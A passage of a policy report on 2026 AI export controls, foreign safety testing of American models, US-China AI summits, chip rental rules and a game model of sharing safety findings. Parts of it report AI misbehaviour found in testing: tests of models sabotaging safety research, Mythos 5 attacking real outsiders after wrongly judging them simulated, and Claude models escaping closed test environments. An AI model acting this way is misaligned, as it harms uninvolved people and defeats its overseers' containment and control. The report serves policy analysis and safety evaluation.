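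| Warnings about flaws and incidents | A description, sometimes a working exploit | Few, since export rules exempt most disclosure of flaws | Rules of 2021 on unpublished flaws |

### British testing of unreleased American models

A foreign institute that tests a model before release normally sends requests to the developer's servers and studies the answers. Some tests also need access to the model's reasoning or to a version without filters. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that several developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators access before release.

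In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI researchers also simulated work inside an AI company to test whether early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage the safety research they were supposed to help with, a danger that hacking tests would miss. Such sabotage could make a model's successors less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

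The British government spent the weekend after the June order lobbying for access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

Neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have said publicly whether the institute's own testing stopped. It probably did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the published accounts mention no exception for foreign governments. The institute could have kept testing older models, which the order did not cover. Any interruption was short, since the institute's testers were running Mythos 5 by July.

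*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during one of AISI's hacking tests, the model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it repeatedly. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

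This finding concerns everyone who uses American models as agents, which is a good argument for letting a foreign institute test them. But the test put strangers at risk, so such testing calls for care. An American official could reasonably ask how a foreign institute contains the models it receives.

AISI next lost access because of a developer's decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says no major model had bypassed the institute in this way before. Anthropic gave no public explanation. At about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as a British government spokesperson pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos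 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The White House request followed later that month, around the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026). Officials wanted to ensure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra only because American officials had already finished with it.

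Britain's AISI could test a model after the American review without much harm, provided it finishes before public release. But if the developer launches the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI's results will come too late to affect the release.

On October 12, after Washington dropped the request, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

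AISI's access survived an export order and a White House request within four months, but no rule protected it. Ministers lobbied for that access, and American developers have their own reasons to want it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so shutting it out would also deprive Americans of useful tests. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that no British strategy should count on AISI's role for more than two years. A University of Surrey paper proposes a guarantee agreed between governments. Such a guarantee would be more useful to testers if it named AISI and set a minimum period for testing before launch.

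Other foreign bodies have waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not have.

### The joint exercises of the institute network

Government institutes also test models together. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. It now concentrates on the science of evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

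The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Subject and main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages. Small differences in set-up changed the scores. |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom (leaders); Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages. They tended to be weaker outside English, and automatic grading needed human checks. |
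| July 2025 | The same nine members | A mix of open and closed models | Agents that might leak data, commit fraud or hack. The group studied test methods and did not try to rank the models. |

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and a later report on agents, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), both from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, list the participants in the second and third joint testing exercises. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

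The United States is missing from both of these lists. The access rules of 2026 cannot explain its absence, since both exercises took place in 2025. The American institute has also stayed in the network. It hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST says it will keep advocating for American interests in the network. Britain became the network's coordinator around that time, as Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported.

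Exercises of this kind are fairly safe from export controls because each participant can download an open model or use a public service. They only have to send each other test questions, settings and results. An order like the one in June would stop only exercises that used the restricted model. However, these exercises cannot replace testing before release because they use models the public already has.

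Some test questions are sensitive too, since a good set about making a pathogen would help someone make one. The Canadian institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method in full but withholding jailbreak details and hazardous biological, chemical and hacking data. Its essay appeared alongside the network's first guide to best practice, which members completed around the time of their summer 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and getting a model to perform as well as it can.

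Using the same testing methods makes it easier for national institutes to manage without shared access to models. If the US government allows only CAISI to test a new model, the British and Japanese institutes can interpret CAISI's results much better when they know exactly how it got them, although they still have to trust that it published the unwelcome results.

### What foreigners can learn from open Chinese models

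Researchers don't need permission to study a Chinese model whose weights are public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or block them. A university with enough hardware can do the same and publish results that others can check on an identical copy of the model.

Access to a model's weights also allows experiments that an ordinary API does not. Researchers can record the model's internal calculations as it produces an answer and look for signs that it recognises a test or conceals something. They can train the model further to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can also keep an old version for years, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it before anyone has repeated the experiment.

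If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, foreign researchers could keep working on the ones already published, and many findings about how language models behave would probably still apply. But the researchers could no longer examine the newest Chinese models in this way, and those are the ones governments most want to know about.

China's draft exempts API access, so foreign testers could still measure much of what a closed model can do. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted service. But a developer hosting a model could watch the tests, adjust the model afterwards or close the testers' accounts. Testers would also find it harder to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

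Chinese researchers already have limited access to American frontier models, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China and no leading American developer publishes the weights of its best model. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, each country would depend mostly on the other's own safety reports, which are rare in China. Chinese developers would also lose free testing by foreign laboratories, which now look for weaknesses in their models and publish results that the developers can use to fix the next version.

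### Working with foreign colleagues

Staff exchanges transfer know-how, which is harder to define than a file. A British tester on secondment to an American developer may learn how a restricted model works without taking anything home. US deemed-export rules can require a licence for sharing such knowledge, as they suddenly did in June for Anthropic's foreign employees.

Access rules restrict university research less. US export rules generally exempt basic research that researchers are free to publish, so an American professor and a Chinese co-author can usually write a paper on testing methods without a licence, though they may still have to check the other institution against sanctions lists. China's draft rules are also lenient towards joint research and published work.

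There is plenty of joint research to protect. Researchers in the United States and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors. However, most American safety research has no foreign co-author, and the best-equipped researchers now work inside companies, where the exemption for publishable research helps less.

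### Warnings about flaws and incidents

When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the person being warned needs a description and perhaps a short program that demonstrates the problem, but doesn't need access to the model. US export rules on hacking tools largely exempt information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, are stricter. They require the maker of a product to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, and they forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. MiniMax, whose M4 model found serious flaws in widely used software, could therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but could not send the same details to CAISI or AISI, which might want to warn hospitals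 or power companies. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule might help Chinese state hackers stockpile flaws, which is another reason foreigners are wary of the system.

The October draft would instead restrict technology that uses AI to find flaws. Going by Xinhua's account, it would probably cover specially trained weights or the software that directs an agent through a program's code, but not a report about a single flaw.

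Defenders elsewhere would then depend on Chinese teams to share what their tools found, and the 2021 rules limit whom those teams may tell. The draft would still let a team publish its tool under an automatic licence, though attackers would get it too. The team could also apply for the easier treatment given to joint research, but proving that a flaw is real often takes some attack code, which could bring the project under the draft's ban on exporting malicious-code technology.

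Warnings about a model's own behaviour face fewer legal barriers. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, and AISI's account of its July incident is also public. A developer in Hangzhou can read both and immediately check its own test environment. Publication works well for lessons like these, which help defenders much more than attackers, but not for a jailbreak that the developer has yet to fix.

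### What rivals can share at low risk

Countries can make sharing information with allies safer by limiting who receives it, but when they work with a rival they have to limit what they share. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, or help the rival more than oneself. It could reveal secrets about another strategic technology, such as the design of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in software that both sides will use.

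They apply these tests to four kinds of research and find two the least difficult. One is verification, or checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The other is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights from theft.

Verification carries less risk because a well-designed check confirms only what the other side has already declared. The paper compares it with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the others would see. AI checks do not yet limit what inspectors learn so precisely. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works, and a partner that helps design the method could build in a way to cheat. The paper proposes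 developing the tools openly and paying people who find weaknesses in them.

Protocols are easier still, since they mostly record what both sides know. The main danger is that governments could push for AI safety standards that favour their own companies, as they often do with other standards.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share. General software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect, reveals little sensitive information, but anyone with access to a shared computing cluster could use that computing power to build something dangerous. Evaluating whether a model can help make chemical weapons draws on knowledge that governments keep secret even from allies.

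This ranking is based on risk and largely leaves out benefit. Negotiating a shared definition of an incident is safe, but it would not have revealed that Mythos 5 attacks strangers. The United States and China would learn the most by testing each other's strongest unreleased models, but that is close to the most dangerous kind of cooperation on the list.

Nuclear history suggests that cooperation also depends on being able to explain a safety technology without revealing sensitive information. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared technology that made other countries' nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s, the United States passed the Soviet Union the basic idea of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to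 explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

Ding argues that complex safety technology is much harder to share, even when both governments would benefit. Experts cannot put everything they know into a document, so they have to work together closely, which requires trust and exposes more secrets. By the 1990s, the locks on nuclear weapons had become more sophisticated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon, and the United States did not share them with China.

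*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is a participant's account by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker recalls that cooperation on nuclear science, power and security followed the political opening of the early 1970s. China started late in all of these fields and was eager to learn, which made it a willing partner but also meant that it had more to gain technically. The two countries' weapons laboratories worked together in the mid-1990s until American allegations of Chinese espionage ended the programme.

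Some contact between American and Chinese experts has continued despite political tensions. In July 2026, experts from both countries met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Since the centre opened, rivalry has derailed official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that co-hosted the meeting.

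If Ding is right, AI researchers in rival countries can share a simple lesson much more easily than a skill. A developer can describe in a paper how leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes an open model harder to misuse. Teaching another country's testers to judge whether an agent is hiding its intentions may take months of working together in person, and rules on deemed exports and staff exchange restrict that kind of work most. The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, though, because they were never consumer products, whereas a technique that makes an AI model safer can also make it sell better.

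### Whether safety research makes rivals stronger

The main objection to sharing safety research is that it can also have commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method reduces harmful answers, but it also made chatbots much more useful, and a country that had kept it secret might have gained a commercial advantage.

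Evaluation methods can also help a rival. To find out how much harm a model can do, testers have to learn how to get the best performance out of it, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own agents. Developers can use a set of realistic hacking tasks with automatic scoring to train a model as well as test it. Even a method that only makes a model more predictable could persuade an army to deploy it.

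One reply is that the danger depends on the research. For example, a method for measuring the computing power used in training does not make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues also observe that if a project would make dangerous systems more capable, this may be a reason not to do it even alone. Most published safety research reaches rivals anyway, so a ban on joint work would often end contact between researchers without keeping the knowledge from rivals.

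A country can benefit when its rival's AI is safer. American companies use a lot of Chinese open-weight models, and an AI agent that escapes from a test in Beijing can attack a server in Ohio. If the Chinese developer Z.ai learned from an American paper how to make safeguards that survive further training, those safeguards would protect many Americans.

These replies are convincing for incident reports, verification methods and safeguards that make open models harder to misuse. They are much weaker for exploit-building tests and for techniques that bring out a model's full ability, which allies can reasonably keep among themselves. The June order restricted access by nationality rather than by type of research. It therefore shut out British government testers looking for dangerous behaviour, but did not stop American companies from publishing training methods that would help developers in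 China.

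## How access rules affect talks between governments

Researchers can share safety lessons by publishing them, but only governments can promise to limit what their companies release. Promises from the United States and China would matter most. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, while both governments were tightening control over their AI technology.

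### The May and September summits

Relations between the United States and China were already strained before the Beijing summit of May 13 to 15. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. But he doubted the talks would be happening if China were leading the race, and he planned to build on American practices and values and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

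Observers disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, specialists saw uncertain promise in the summit's new channels for consultation. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more favorable and credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

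In late July, Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda at the US-China summit in Washington in September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts on these agreements, and neither passage mentions intellectual property or access to models. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, though analysts thought the summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

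The White House announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese government's version calls the forum the AI Dialogue.

The incident channel is the more practical of the two results, but most of its details are missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou and broke into an American company's servers, a warning within hours could help the company. But the Chinese developer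 would first have to tell its own government, and officials would have to decide whether to admit what had happened.

Bessent set out the plan for Shenzhen in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the published agenda came to access rules, though the two governments can share how they test models without letting each other test them.

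### The November rule on rented chips

American rules have kept the most advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop this.

Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes.

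"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, these chips would take about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips from one data centre to run experiments or adapt a model, but probably not enough to keep up with the frontier. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to operate as one, so splitting the work between them does not help.

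The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. American-owned data centres in those countries are exempt, though their suppliers have to file reports. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

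This approach avoids much of the legal difficulty with the June order against Anthropic, because it mainly controls chips, which actually cross borders, and bases the licence on how the buyer will use them. It also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the unenforced control on model weights. The United States therefore went to Shenzhen with tighter limits on computing power and no general published rule on exporting the weights of its best models.

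China's Foreign Ministry immediately objected, calling the measures economic coercion that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

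American politics explains the rule's timing at least as well as a bargaining tactic would. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note published on December 2, recounts that Democrats had just won Congress and that leaks had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release, which is unusual in a press release from a Commerce Department bureau. The Treasury therefore wrote the restriction while its secretary, Bessent, was preparing to discuss AI safety with China.

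The two governments can still make the rule part of a deal. It took effect on November 19, the day of the meeting, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027, and the department can revise it afterwards. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the chip rule or access to models.

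According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would go further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so it is unclear whether China considers itself bound by anything new.

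The same problem affects the "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on them, but Xinhua mentions no such agreement. At the wider APEC meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

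Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned the exchange of testing practices that he had announced nine days earlier. Officials may have held the exchange quietly or postponed it. The next opportunity for the leaders is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN dialogue

China is also building a forum without the United States. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It will be based in Shanghai and aims to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

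Membership of the organisation may bring easier access to Chinese technology. When China proposed its new export list in October, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Xie and Huang's Xinhua report on the spokesperson's answers gives no details of what this means in practice.

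The promise can hardly be worth much for most Chinese models, since the draft already makes API access and open release easy for users everywhere. Members could benefit mainly where the draft requires an ordinary licence. For example, a ministry in Kazakhstan that wanted an unpublished model on its own servers might get permission in days, while a bank in Dubai waited nine weeks. This advantage is small today because nearly all the best Chinese models are open-weight, but it would grow if their developers stopped releasing the weights.

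In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. All member states can take part, including the United States, China and the many countries aligned with neither. But the UN has no frontier models or chips to distribute, and the dialogue cannot order a government to license an export. The United States has also opposed a central role for the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to take control of AI.

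China presents its Shanghai organisation as compatible with the UN's work. The founding agreement refers to the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. A developing country can reasonably take part in both, using the UN to argue for fair rules and the Shanghai organisation to get technology and training.

### Whether access rewards alignment

Indonesia's case shows how a country's access to AI could come to depend on its ties with other governments. Indonesia joined China's organisation in July and may therefore get easier terms for Chinese models. Four months later, the United States made it one of the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. The United States cited the risk of diversion and imposed the same requirement on Singapore, a close US security partner. The requirement was therefore probably not a punishment for joining, though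 Indonesian officials could reasonably wonder whether it was.

American policy has not consistently rewarded allies either. The June order cut off Britain and Japan along with everyone else, and in September the White House tried to keep new models from British testers. Proposals to tie access more closely to political alignment, such as a "trusted partners" scheme for the G7 and a broader Pax Silica, are still under discussion.

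China's most capable open models are available even to American companies that want to compete with Chinese ones. Access can reward alignment only if others cannot get it, and so far very little Chinese AI is restricted in this way. There would be clearer evidence that access is used as a reward if China refused to license a closed model to a non-member on terms it had given a similar member, or if the United States stopped requiring chip licences for a country that had just joined Pax Silica.

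### Suspicion and retaliation

Critics of access controls worry that the controls make safety talks harder. If a government asks for a rival's testing methods while trying to slow that rival down, the rival has reason to suspect the request. After Shenzhen, Bessent told an interviewer that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and he noted with approval that the new rule had curtailed Chinese companies' remote access to chips. A Chinese official could conclude from these remarks that Washington equates safety with staying ahead.

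Each government can also use the other's restrictions as an excuse for its next one. Four days after China published its draft export list, its Commerce Ministry protested against an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The chip rule followed within a month. The sequence does not prove retaliation, because Chinese officials had been discussing limits on models since June and the American rule had its own domestic causes.

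The 2025 trade war is a clearer case. China began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). China and the United States later suspended some of their controls as part of the truce. Controls had led to more controls, but they also gave each government something to offer in return for relief.

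The November chip rule did not prevent a warm meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport the day after China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. If the rule did any damage, it was probably to the technical work. Ng also quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who suggested that the two sides might start with farm trade because it is easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Progress on farm trade may build trust, as Chen hopes, but it would not give the two governments a way to test AI models.

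### A shared interest and the power to act on it

Controls can also make an agreement easier to reach. A government that restricts its own companies' models has accepted that some models are dangerous, and it needs an office that can identify them. China's spokesperson justified the proposed ban on AI-generated malicious code partly by the harm that could follow if non-state groups obtained it. American officials worry about the same groups, and neither government benefits when criminals use a free model to rob a bank, whichever country the model came from.

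A government also needs legal power over its developers to keep a promise about them. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would let a company publish the weights of a model that can build working exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Under its draft rules, China could enforce this by refusing the licence a developer would need to publish such a model. The United States would probably need Congress to pass a law, because its voluntary framework and export rules do little to restrict open-weight models. The lack of a law might make little practical difference, since the leading American developers already keep their best models closed, but China would be unlikely to accept a deal that legally bound only its own companies.

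Export controls would not be enough for a more ambitious deal, because they apply when technology leaves the country and cannot limit how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. Each government would also want proof that the other was complying, but methods for checking claims about AI training are still immature.

The controls have probably made a narrow agreement about published models more feasible and a broad agreement about the pace of development less likely. The tools China has drafted suit the narrow agreement well. The American chip rule mainly affects how fast China can develop AI, the subject on which the two governments trust each other least.

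### Whether the United States can slow down alone

Some supporters of tight controls want them because they would like AI development to slow down. Rhodium Group attributes this argument to Anthropic and to many people in Washington who favour a hard line on technology exports to China. The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Developers already do this in part, and full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, may be near. If that step is powerful and dangerous enough, the United States would want to approach it slowly and carefully. But doing so would use up its lead, and if China carried on at full speed, it might get there first with fewer precautions. On this view, the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China too.

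Opponents of tighter controls, including Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, see self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development. They argue that the controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States would have more influence if China stayed dependent on American computing power. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to China, and Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

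Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, the US government would enforce the new rule on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw licences for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may now buy.

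| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Tighter controls | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

These figures allow a rough test of the claim about self-reliance. Suppose the opponents are completely right, and Chinese production grows slowly under looser controls and quickly under tighter ones. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Tighter controls would have lost American companies sales without widening or narrowing the gap. If Chinese production instead grows at the same rate under either policy, tighter controls leave a clearly larger gap.

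China also seems determined to become self-reliant whatever Washington does. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s even though they can get licences. This makes it less likely that looser rules would keep China dependent on American chips. It also means that chip controls constrain China less each year as Chinese manufacturers improve.

However, more computing power does little to guarantee a slowdown. The American government could use a larger lead to be careful or to go faster, and its companies would still be racing each other. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The United States may need to slow China before it can slow down itself, as the argument claims, but nothing currently commits Washington to slowing down. Rhodium Group itself thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two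 scenarios, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

### A simple model of sharing safety findings

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how access rules affect cooperation. The American and Chinese governments each have a safety finding, such as a way to detect when an agent is hiding its intentions, and each decides whether to share it before knowing what the other will do. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

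| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States withholds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments do best if both share. Each then scores 3, and would score only 2 by withholding while the other shares, so neither gains by cheating. But a government that shares risks scoring 0 if the other withholds.

Let *p* be the chance, in American eyes, that China will share. Sharing pays 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Withholding pays 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, which comes to 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Sharing is the better choice if

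3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/2.

Now suppose that export rules make sharing a burden. Lawyers have to review the finding, a licence takes months, and an official who makes a mistake risks prosecution. If this costs 0.5 whenever a government shares, the condition becomes

3*p* − 0.5 > 1 + *p*, that is, *p* > 3/4.

An American government that thought there was a 60% chance of Chinese cooperation would have shared before the burden was added but would now withhold. China can work this out and will become less willing to share as well. A modest burden can therefore end an exchange that both sides wanted, even though each would still get a payoff of 2.5 if both shared.

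Under the model, governments may also do better to start with findings they lose little by sharing. Suppose a government that shares alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, because it loses little by publishing an incident report and the report also helps its own companies. Without a licensing burden, sharing is then the better choice when *p* exceeds 1/3. Exempting such reports from export rules would keep the threshold at 1/3.

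The game simplifies real negotiations. It is played once, whereas Trump and Xi expect to meet in December for the fourth time this year, and both sides learn from each exchange how far to trust the other. It assumes that a shared finding is true and complete, but a government could pass on a harmless result and withhold an alarming one. It gives both countries the same payoffs, although the country that is behind usually has more to learn. The findings also belong mostly to companies, which may refuse to share them even if their government wants to.

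The model also treats a control only as an obstacle to cooperation. A licensing office that can clear a finding quickly might make officials more willing to share it, because they would no longer have to guess whether they were giving away a secret. A country that restricts its own dangerous models may also convince its rival that it is serious about safety, which would raise the rival's estimate of *p*. Whether the 2026 controls have had that effect depends on how each government interprets the other's motives, and the two accounts of Shenzhen give little reason for confidence about that.
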